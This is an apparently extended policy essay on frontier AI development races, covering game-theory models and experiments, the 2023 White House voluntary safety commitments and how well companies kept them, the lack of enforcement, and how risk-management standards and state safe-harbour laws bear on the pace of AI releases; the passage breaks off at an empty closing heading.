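OpenAI made an early attempt to improve these conditions in 2018, when it promised to help a safety-minded rival that was about to build artificial general intelligence instead of competing with it. Its Charter expressed concern about a race that left no time for adequate precautions, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). A leader that believed the promise could take time over safety tests without worrying that OpenAI would overtake it, so its exposure would be low. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, OpenAI was promising to act as if its enmity towards such a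 rival were zero.

Despite the promise, OpenAI was still competing with its rivals in late 2026. In 2025 it shortened its safety tests to keep up with them, according to the Financial Times' sources. OpenAI may not have broken its word, since it could argue that no rival was close enough, or that those that were close weren't careful enough. But the promise left that judgement to OpenAI, which had the most to lose from deciding that the moment had come, and set no penalty for breaking it, so a company that never intended to stop could have made the same promise.

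### Newer models of the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies developing AI from the point where it can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human experts in every field. In the main scenario, competition gets them there in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule, set to maximise the companies' combined payoff, would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6 per cent.

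A company in the model accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the danger by at least *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*. Here *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits, *π* is the share of the stakes that comes from the prize for commercial leadership, and *κ* measures how much finishing earlier improves a company's odds of winning that prize. With Gan's values, this comes to 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3 per cent a month. If a rule delays every company equally, no company falls behind and the full reduction in danger counts, so a month's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the danger by 0.25 per cent.

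Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would collapse, because every company would gain by speeding up again. If one company still slowed to the pace of the common rule by itself, its two rivals would cut the share of computing power they use for research from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk would fall from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule achieves. If every company had to raise the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, all three would race faster, offsetting some of the benefit, and the risk would still be 54 per cent.

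In Gan's model, as in the one from 2013, the risk rises with the number of racing companies, from 53 per cent for two to 81 per cent for four. Gan also found that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their research findings immediately, since none could then get ahead. In practice, companies publish more slowly and less completely. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who would benefit from the published findings.

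These percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 75 per cent and the 18 months from a scenario by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and then chose *κ* so that the companies would race at the assumed speed, so the model is not evidence that real competition is this strong. With a starting risk of 25 per cent, the common rule still cuts it to about 4 per cent, but competition for the prize then explains less than half of the difference. The collapse of the pledge also depends on the assumption that each company picks one pace and keeps it, so none can punish a rival by speeding up later.

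In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Fudenberg and Koh ask whether the firms will pace themselves, that is, slow down enough for safety work to keep up.

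Whether firms can sustain a safe pace depends on how dangerous racing is. In one example, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety knowledge advances at half the firms' top speed. If the danger from racing, measured on the same scale, is below 0.5, the firms can't sustain a safe pace. Above 1, constant racing by both firms is no longer stable. In between, both racing and keeping a safe pace are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. At a danger of 0.9, both firms would be better off keeping a safe pace, but a firm with a small lead gets a payoff of 0.3396 if it slows down against a rival determined to race, compared with 0.3448 if it races immediately.

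This gives promises a larger role than they have in Gan's model. In the middle range, a believable promise could move both firms from racing to pacing without a regulator. A firm that cheats is still penalized, because it sets off a race that hurts it too. But this penalty deters cheating only if the firms themselves believe that racing is dangerous and notice cheating in time.

Companies often keep their newest models private for a while, so Fudenberg and Koh added a delay before a rival can see a firm's progress. In the example above, a firm that secretly raced for six months would build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival could react. Pacing fails once the delay exceeds a certain length, unless the danger is so high that firms would hold back anyway. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's, could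 shorten the delay.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information about teams' progress makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh found that it can make the race easier to restrain. The results differ mostly because of timing. When teams make one irreversible choice, learning that a rival is close only encourages them to gamble, but teams that can keep adjusting can use the same knowledge to respond to a rival that cheats. AI companies do keep adjusting, which favours openness unless a lead grows too quickly for others to respond in time. An evaluator might avoid part of the problem by confirming that a company is keeping to an agreed pace without publishing how far ahead it is.

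### Testing the race on people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of the evolutionary race for money. They analysed 338 participants, recruited online and matched in pairs. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The player in front won a prize but could lose everything, with a probability that rose with their share of unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the version. A player who chose unsafe development half the time in the riskiest version had a 45 per cent chance of losing everything.

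Neither preregistered prediction was confirmed. Players made unsafe choices about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent, and their general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. The clearest pattern, found only in later exploratory analysis, was that players were more likely to make an unsafe choice if their opponent had just made one. For a player who was level with their opponent and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after an unsafe choice by the opponent as after a safe one.

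The evidence on the effect of falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often overall. But race position had a statistically significant effect only when the model also accounted for a player's first move, and that effect depended on the player's previous move. The analysis also can't establish cause and effect, because every choice reflects the whole history of the game.

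Even so, the players responded to each other, which supports models in which rivals react. In the basic evolutionary model, every team is either always safe or always unsafe. When Fernández Domingos and Han added players that copy their opponent's last move, copiers that began safely did best at the highest risk level, and copiers that began unsafely did best at the middle level. This suggests that opening moves matter, and that early restraint is more likely to spread if companies take the danger seriously.

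Language models are not yet a good substitute for human players. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the same game with groups of two to five AI models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Some models could state the rules but lost track of the score, and rewording the game could change how they played. Unsafe choices didn't rise steadily with the number of players, but because of these problems, that result is weak evidence against the theory that more competitors make a race more dangerous.

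Neither experiment let players make binding pledges or punish those who broke them. Han and colleagues cite older experiments in which commitments helped people cooperate, but those involved other dilemmas, such as environmental agreements, in which players were not racing each other. Fernández Domingos and Han list commitments, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns among the things to test next.

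## The White House pledges of 2023 and the enforcement they lacked

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made public promises to the White House about AI safety. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, when the White House called the promises "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation". Elon Musk's xAI never publicly signed, and it isn't clear whether the White House asked it to, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*.

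The companies promised to:

1. red-team their models, which means having staff and outside experts attack them to find dangerous behaviour
2. work towards sharing information about risks with one another and with governments
3. protect the weights of unreleased models, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need in order to run it
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws
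5. develop ways for users to tell whether sound or images came from AI
6. report publicly on what their models can do, where they fail and how they performed in safety tests
7. prioritise research on harms to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy
8. develop and deploy frontier systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

### How much room the wording left

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the pledges in full, and parts of them are fairly specific. For example, red-teamers have to look at whether a model could copy itself or help someone make a biological weapon. Other parts are so vague that they would be hard to break. Companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and they need to publish the results of tests for dangerous capabilities only as far as is responsible.

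Where the July commitments mention particular models, they cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. It's unclear whether the frontier stays where it was in July 2023 or moves as models improve. If it moves, a company chasing the leader could release a model almost as strong as the leader's without having promised to red-team it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of the AI race, a team that knows it is behind has the most reason to take risks.

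The version for the September signatories, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), compares a new model with the same company's previous best, so it covers companies that are catching up. But it has more qualifiers. Companies would red-team and share information in ways consistent with their "contractual obligations", which they negotiate themselves. They would look for the listed dangers "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

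None of the eight commitments concerns pace. They set no minimum time for testing, set no level of danger at which a company would stop, and don't require a company to hold back a model that does badly in its tests. The White House wrote in its preface that companies have a duty to make sure products are safe before introducing them to the public, but it didn't make that duty a numbered commitment. OpenAI could therefore cut its testing from months to days in 2025 without clearly breaking a commitment. The promises on red-teaming and reporting apply to public releases, so they do little to slow the race to train stronger models.

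### What the companies disclosed

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well all 16 signatories had kept their promises. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage of the original text. The commitment on protecting weights, for example, became three indicators: secure storage, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights.

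For each company and indicator, Wang and colleagues searched for evidence that the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis so that each company controlled its own score. For indicators about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations and agreed on 75.6 per cent of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. That is fairly high disagreement for yes-or-no questions, and the team blames much of it on the commitments' vague wording.

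| Signed | Score (share of the 30 indicators) | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

The average across all 16 companies was 53 per cent. The paper's text gives Palantir and Scale AI 37 per cent each, but its detailed score sheet gives both higher figures. The table uses the score sheet's figures, which match the published averages.

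The early signatories scored much higher than the later ones, but signing early may explain little of the difference. Six of the first seven belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, and had the six highest scores. Inflection, the only early signatory outside the Forum, scored below the average for the September group. Wang and colleagues think the first group's business practices probably already fitted the commitments better. Inflection's score suggests that a company's size and type mattered more than when it signed, though one company is too few to be sure.

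Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each satisfied two of the three indicators, Amazon and Google each satisfied one, and ten other companies satisfied none. The paper again gives two scores for Palantir, 0 per cent in the text and 100 per cent in the score sheet. The average for this commitment is 17 per cent with the lower score and 23 per cent with the higher one, and the paper reports both averages.

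The highest average, 92 per cent, was for marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of the companies made no models that produced either and received full marks because they had nothing to label. Anthropic was one of them, since Claude produced only text. Without the four points it received this way, its overall score would fall from 80 to 77 per cent.

### Why a zero doesn't prove a broken promise

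A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence that a company had done something, though the company may have done it without disclosing it. Only the sixth commitment clearly required companies to publish reports on their models, and companies have good reasons not to reveal how they guard model weights, because the details could help a thief.

The companies probably scored low on weight security more because they keep their measures secret than because they neglect them, since they have a commercial reason to stop rivals from stealing their models. When MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories about their progress in 2024, it found some on cybersecurity and insider threats, according to FedScoop. That evidence isn't strong either, since it rested largely on what the companies chose to tell a journalist.

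A lack of public evidence more strongly suggests a broken promise when the promise was to publish. All 16 companies reported what their flagship models could do, information that also helps advertise them. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) received credit for reporting safety evaluations. None of the other 11 can claim to have kept the promise privately, though some might argue that their models weren't powerful enough to fall under the commitment.

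The study's scores can also be too high. Wang and colleagues gave a company credit for a helpful step even if it also did something that worked against the same goal. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because of its work with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

### Did companies keep only the convenient promises?

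Companies did best on several indicators that served their business or required little effort. Besides reporting capabilities, 15 of the 16 described unsuitable uses for their models, which may also help protect them from complaints. All 16 met the indicator for joining an information-sharing forum because they all belonged to a government-run consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, and only they had red-teamed for every danger on the White House's list.

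Paying outsiders to find flaws is an exception to this pattern. It is cheap for a large company and useful to it, yet the average score for that commitment was only 34 per cent. Eight companies scored zero, and secrecy doesn't explain those scores well, because a company has to publicize a reward to attract reports.

It's also hard to tell whether the pledges changed anything. Wang and colleagues didn't compare the signatories with companies that hadn't signed, or with the same companies before 2023, so their scores can't show the effect of signing. Early research on Responsible Care had a similar problem. Prem Trivedi of the think tank New America told FedScoop that these were not "game-changing commitments", and many of them covered work the companies were probably doing anyway. Such a promise can still be useful if it stops a company from giving up the work later, when a rival gets close,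 but somebody has to hold the company to it.

### Who was supposed to enforce them?

The White House published the pledges but left most of their terms undefined, so each company decided for itself how much red-teaming was enough. A regulator would normally fill such gaps with detailed rules or case-by-case rulings.

Wang and colleagues found that the White House had created no mechanism for monitoring the companies or for telling the public what they had done, and outsiders had to improvise one. In December 2024, for instance, the Brennan Center (2025), a policy institute at New York University, emailed Amazon's press office asking for a statement on the company's progress. Amazon was free to ignore the request, and the institute had no right to inspect Amazon's records.

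The companies also judged their own compliance. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), an assessment of several forms of AI governance, states that "every component is self-referential". Meta thought that publishing material about its models fulfilled its promise to share information, while Wang and colleagues counted only information that went beyond what was already public. Salesforce pointed to its rewards for reporting software flaws, but didn't specify that they covered its AI systems. These may be honest disagreements about vague words, but no one had the authority to settle them.

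The pledges carried no penalty for a breach, so a company would have faced none from the White House even if every breach came to light. Better monitoring could still have helped if the companies were in an assurance game, where each prefers to keep its pledges as long as it expects the others to keep theirs.

A company could also change or drop its promises without anyone's permission. The White House text never changed after September 2023, but the safety frameworks that many of the same companies publish show what can happen when a company is free to revise its own promises. These frameworks describe which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks and followed 710 commitments through 12 revisions. Zhu found that 75 per cent of the changes weakened or removed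 a commitment. The developers' own accounts of their revisions did not clearly identify 64 per cent of the material changes, and did not mention 30 per cent even vaguely. The accounts were less likely to disclose a change that weakened a commitment than one that strengthened it.

Zhu relied on an AI model for the first round of coding and was the only person to check it, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Weaker text also doesn't always mean weaker practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that a company might improve its internal procedures while simplifying its public document. But a rival deciding whether to wait can see only the document, and if it thinks the company has weakened its commitments, it has a reason to weaken its own.

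### Substitutes for a regulator

American consumer law comes closest to making such promises enforceable. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) explains that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices, meaning those that mislead reasonable consumers to their detriment. This applies even to claims a company had no duty to make. In 2020 the FTC accused the video-call company Zoom of advertising end-to-end encryption while keeping keys that could have given it access to customers' meetings. Zoom settled by agreeing to run a better security programme and paid no fine.

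An AI company would run a similar risk if it told customers that outside experts had tested a model when they hadn't. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), a study of how the law on unfair and deceptive practices applies to AI, reports an FTC warning that disclaimers may not cure an otherwise deceptive message. But this law is poorly suited to enforcing most of the White House pledges. It's hard to prove that a company failed to empower a team "generally". A company that openly abandons a promise may not be deceiving anyone from then on. Skipping a test could endanger the public without making the product worse for its buyer. And the FTC often investigates security claims only after a data breach, which is too late to prevent the breach.

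State attorneys general can bring similar cases, and *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* predicts that they will become more important because the FTC's priorities under President Trump are uncertain. In 2024 the attorney general of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI tool for summarising patients' records, over its claims about how rarely the tool made serious errors. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to describe its product's accuracy more carefully. The company had advertised a specific error rate that investigators could check, whereas the White House pledges contain no such numbers.

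Investors can sue too, usually after they have lost money. After two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX, Boeing's shareholders sued its directors for failing to oversee aircraft safety, and settled for $237.5 million in 2021. A disaster at an AI company could lead to a similar claim. Before a disaster, though, investors may well prefer an early launch to a long period of testing, so they are unlikely to sue a company for rushing, and some might object if it waited.

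Governments and other large customers could write safety promises into their contracts, then legally enforce them or threaten to take their money elsewhere. This only works if the customer wants the safeguard. The US Department of War used its buying power against safeguards in a dispute with Anthropic, which the Center for AI Safety covered in *AI Safety Newsletter #69*. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, although a court in California had found a parallel one unconstitutional, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. The dispute was not about the 2023 pledges, but other suppliers could reasonably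 conclude that insisting on a safeguard may lose them a customer.

A company's board has more direct power than any of these outsiders because it can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The pledges weren't the issue there either, but the episode suggests that a board can struggle to use its formal powers if employees side with management.

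Anthropic has tried to give its board some protection from commercial pressure. According to the company, a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect directors and, over time, a majority of the board. Anthropic also gives the board and the trust its regular reports on the risks of its models. This lets people who don't profit from a launch question it. But they may still decide that a promise has become unwise, and the public can't make them enforce it.

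Whistleblowers can supply the information that the other substitutes for enforcement require. Anthropic lets employees anonymously report violations of its safety framework, but internal reports help only if managers act on them. Two OpenAI employees who emailed their executives about poor monitoring got little response. Reporting outside the company is risky because American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and breaking a voluntary promise is often legal.

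The remaining means of enforcement is damage to a company's reputation, which has the advantage that anyone can inflict it. In early 2025 Anthropic removed the White House commitments from its web page of voluntary promises. A watchdog group, The Midas Project, noticed within days, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark then said the company still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). By August the commitments were back on Anthropic's list.

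Public criticism may have caused that reversal, though the order of events doesn't prove it. But restoring a line on a web page takes almost no effort, and outsiders could see at once that the line was gone. If a company quietly cut two weeks from the testing of its next model, it would save valuable time, and The Midas Project would have no web page to compare.

### After the change of administration

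President Trump took office in January 2025 and immediately rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI. That order had required leading companies to give the government safety test results for powerful models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). The voluntary commitments were separate, and Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid them. But the administration that had asked for them, and had said it would remind the companies of their responsibilities, had left office.

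FedScoop had asked all 16 signatories after the November election whether they would keep their promises. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position hadn't changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent statements about working with the government or developing AI responsibly, but didn't clearly say yes. None of the companies FedScoop quoted renounced the pledges. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought it unlikely that companies would stop investing in many of the areas the pledges covered.

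The pledges have no fixed expiry date. The signatories intended them to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", so they may still have been in force when Trump obtained his own one-page accord from several of the same companies in September 2026. The 2023 pledges don't specify which country's regulations count, how much those regulations must cover, or who decides when the condition is met. A company could argue that European or Californian law has already replaced its promises, though critics could object that there is no equivalent federal law.

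## Risk-management standards for AI, 2023–2026

The White House pledges left each company to decide how much testing was enough. Risk-management standards are more demanding because they set out who should assess a risk, what to write down and who has to approve the result. But most don't limit how much risk a company may take, so a company can follow one carefully and still rush.

### How the main standards work

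The American framework, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), is voluntary and meant for any industry. It divides the work into four functions:

- *Govern*: assign responsibility for risks and set policies for handling them.
- *Map*: establish what the system is for, who might misuse it, and how much risk the organisation will tolerate.
- *Measure*: test the system and keep track of the risks.
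- *Manage*: decide whether to go ahead, which risks to treat first, and what to do if something goes wrong.

The functions break down into 72 more specific outcomes. They amount to a process rather than a fixed set of controls, as arc42's *NIST AI RMF* points out. In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. The profile suggests actions for 12 risks, including false answers stated confidently and information that could help someone make a biological weapon.

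The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, published two further documents in 2023. ISO/IEC 23894 adapts general advice on risk management to AI. Because it contains only guidance, auditors can't certify a company against it. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a company's "management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities, records and reviews through which it runs its AI work. An annex lists 38 controls, and a company can leave one out if it records why. Outside auditors can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, much as they do with the environmental standard ISO 14001. Certification covers how the company manages its AI and doesn't establish that a particular model is safe.

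Neither the NIST framework nor ISO/IEC 42001 had changed much by late 2026. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists version 1.0 as under revision. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, which have little to do with how fast companies develop AI. European standards bodies adopted ISO/IEC 42001 in 2026 without altering its requirements, according to BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026).

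Europe is also writing standards to support a law, the EU's AI Act, which places duties on companies that provide "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the technical standards for meeting those duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission checks each standard against the law before citing it in the EU's Official Journal. Once a standard is cited, the authorities presume that a company following it meets the duties the standard covers.

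The first of these standards, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN and CENELEC published it in July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). BSI (2026), the British standards body, found that the older ISO/IEC 42001 standard doesn't match the AI Act's quality-management duties as written, so a company can't simply use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate instead. A draft of a companion standard on risk management went out for comment in May 2026.

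None of these standards is specifically for frontier models. The NIST profile probably comes closest, because it covers weapons information, but it contains only suggestions. The EU handles the most capable general-purpose models mainly through a separate Code of Practice.

### One release, two acceptable outcomes

Suppose a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is about to release a model. In its tests, attackers get the model to help them break into computer networks in 4 of every 100 attempts. Retraining the model to fix this will take six weeks, and a rival is launching in two.

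The standard requires the company to have criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, but management chooses them. Here, management has decided not to release any model with a "high" risk and to require a named executive's approval to release one with a "medium" risk. Staff assess how likely the misuse is and how much it could harm the company and other people, and they rate the risk as high. They then have to plan a treatment, compare it with the standard's list of controls, and get management to approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains.

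| Record | If the company waits | If the company releases |
|---|---|---|
| Risk criteria | No release at "high" | No release at "high" |
| Impact assessment | Intruders could damage networks and steal data | The same |
| Risk assessment | High, then low after retraining | High, then medium after new monitoring |
| Treatment plan | Retrain the model, which takes six weeks | Watch for abuse and ban offenders, ready in ten days; retrain later |
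| List of controls | Controls used or left out, with reasons | The same, with monitoring added |
| Acceptance of remaining risk | An executive signs after six weeks | An executive signs before the rival's launch |

Both files could pass an audit. The auditor can object if an assessment is missing, if nobody with authority signed it, or if the company ignored its own criteria. A good auditor would also ask why monitoring turns a high risk into a medium one. But the standard contains no number that would settle that question, and management could change its criteria as long as it recorded the change. Auditors usually return once a year, so the model might be on sale for months before one reads the file.

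The NIST framework would have much the same result. It calls for the company to document its risk tolerance and then decide whether to proceed with deployment. When catastrophic risks are present, it advises companies to stop development and deployment safely until they can manage those risks. This is the closest any of these documents comes to a stop rule, but the company itself decides whether a risk is catastrophic, and it faces no consequences if it continues.

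The paperwork still has some value. Under a working management system, the OpenAI employees' emailed warning about poor monitoring should have led to a risk assessment and a decision signed by a named person. An executive who has to sign for a risk may think harder about it, but that is much weaker pressure than having no legal way to release the model.

### Standards that fix a limit

Aviation and nuclear safety rules also require a lot of procedure, but they combine it with limits that a company can't set for itself or relax to keep up with a competitor. Under American guidance for large airliners, a catastrophic failure is acceptable only if its probability is about one in a billion per flight hour or lower. American nuclear rules limit the radiation dose that any member of the public may receive from a licensed site's operations to 1 millisievert a year.

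If a similar rule allowed no more than 1 in 1,000 attacks to succeed, the imagined company would be 40 times over the limit, and its executive could not sign off on the model. The company would have to retrain it, and so would a rival with the same problem.

It would be harder to show that the retrained model met the limit. If the true success rate were 1 in 1,000, about 3,000 attacks in a row would all fail only 5 per cent of the time, so the company would need roughly that many consecutive failures to be fairly confident. Even then, the calculation assumes that the test attacks resemble real ones, whereas real attackers look for whatever the testers missed and share what works. A count of successful attacks also leaves out how much damage each one does.

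Fixed limits can fail in other industries too. Before the two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing had classed a malfunction of the plane's flight-control software as less than catastrophic, so the strictest limit didn't apply. A regulator has to check the company's analysis as well as the final number.

Although it supports a binding law, Europe's draft standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Companies must set their own objective criteria, which have to concern people's health, safety and fundamental rights, not risks to the company. They must also consider foreseeable misuse and the generally acknowledged state of the art. These requirements would make it easier for a regulator to challenge a weak criterion than under ISO/IEC 42001, but two companies could still set different limits.

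Some AI executives now say they want something closer to the aviation model. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models, and for the government to block or reverse the release of any that fall short, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The passages quoted in the analysis don't give a level of risk at which a model would fail, and someone would have to choose one.

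### Could a certificate make waiting pay?

A standard that permits rushing might still discourage it indirectly, if customers, insurers or courts treated careful companies better.

Customers could use certificates to identify careful developers. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that outside audits could build trust in AI, and that they work best against a defined set of expectations. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* lists Anthropic, IBM (for its Granite models), the software company UiPath and Singapore's Changi Airport as holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Amazon's cloud division announced a certificate covering four named services in November 2024, before Anthropic received its own in January 2025, although the handbook describes Anthropic's as the first.

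A customer can't learn much about dangerous capabilities from a certificate that suits both an airport and a frontier developer. The certificate also covers only the activities listed on it. A company could certify the service it sells to businesses and leave out the research team training its next model, so a customer would need to read the scope. A careless company could use the certificate as the kind of "smoke screen" that King and Lenox described in Responsible Care.

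There doesn't yet seem to be any good evidence that certification has changed how AI companies behave. It may be too early, since ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the auditors, appeared only in 2025. ISO 14001 seemed to improve companies' compliance with environmental law, but government inspectors were already enforcing that law.

Some also hope that standards will equalise costs, so that a careful company no longer pays for precautions its rivals skip. In a draft request for the AI Act's standards, the European Commission said they should support equal conditions of competition. Equal costs don't necessarily slow a race, though. In the two-company example, if paperwork costs each company 1 whether it waits or rushes, every payoff falls by 1 and rushing is still better by 2. To slow the race, a standard would have to make every company delay in the same circumstances, so that waiting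 puts none of them at a disadvantage. A standard that lets each company set its own risk tolerance doesn't do that.

Insurers could reward caution with cheaper cover, as they did for nuclear utilities with good INPO ratings. But the discount would have to depend on what the company did, because a company that could rush and still keep its certificate would get the cheaper policy anyway. Insurers also normally set prices from past claims, and there is no long record of claims for the worst AI disasters. Those disasters might also cost more than a policy would pay.

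Standards may have more influence in court. Negligence cases often depend on whether a company took reasonable care, and a judge or jury can consult a recognised standard to decide. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) thinks NIST's draft profile on AI and cybersecurity, although voluntary, could become a benchmark for diligence. That would make it riskier to ignore the standard, but would do less to stop a company that follows the procedure and releases its system anyway.

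The company might worry more about its own records. If a file showed that staff rated a risk as high and management lowered the rating days before a rival's launch, that would probably matter to a jury. This gives managers a reason to wait, but also a reason to discourage staff from rating risks as high.

### Safe harbours in state law

Some American states have offered legal protection to companies that follow a standard. Such a "safe harbour" can persuade companies to adopt a procedure they would otherwise ignore, but it can also weaken the pressure to wait. In the two-company example, both companies would rush again if a certificate halved the expected penalty of 2.5 and they could rush without losing the certificate.

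The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) included a broad protection of this kind. Companies would have a defence if they followed a recognised risk framework and took steps to find and correct violations. The risk-management publisher IRMI notes that the law named both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. The law covered discrimination by AI systems, for example in hiring or lending, but not dangerous capabilities.

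That defence no longer exists. Colorado postponed the law's main duties from February to June 2026, then replaced the law in May, before they took effect. The replacement focuses on giving people notice and a human review when AI affects an important decision about them, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The new law's main duties start in January 2027. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* reports that legislators also removed the duty of reasonable care and the required risk-management programme, which were much of what companies had needed the defence for.

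The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* includes a safe harbour that came into force on 1 January 2026. A company can escape liability for a violation it discovers through internal review if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. It can also escape liability for a violation it discovers through testing, whether or not it follows a framework. Even without the safe harbour, the state must give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing.

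The Texas law's protection is unlikely to influence a frontier developer's launch date. Ferraro and Saber (2025) point out in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* that the law prohibits only a few intentional harms. A company that rushed out a model with a known weakness, but didn't intend anyone to misuse it, would probably not have broken the law and so wouldn't need the protection. The largest fine for a single violation that can't be corrected is $200,000, although continuing violations can cost up to $40,000 a day. The state can't seek a fine over a system that nobody has deployed, so the law doesn't affect the race to train models.

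California considered a more generous bargain but dropped it. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes a proposal, promoted by an organisation called Fathom, to give companies some protection from liability in exchange for voluntary certification by an independent body. An early version of the bill, SB 813, required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. The final version, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, contains no such presumption in its official summary, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

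The final law sets up a voluntary system for approving independent assessors. It takes effect in January 2027, and a state agency then has another year to take the first required steps, including forming working groups to identify suitable standards. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. Together, the laws could eventually make audits more reliable, but they don't require any developer to be audited.

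Illinois's law on frontier AI sets a tougher condition than the Texas provision, which rewards a company just for having a process. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a developer can comply with a designated federal standard instead of the state's rules, but only if that standard matches the state's requirements for catastrophic-risk assessments and independent audits. A developer that takes this option and then fails to meet the federal standard has broken the Illinois law. NIST's framework doesn't require an outside audit, so it probably wouldn't qualify.

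### Too slow, and written by industry?

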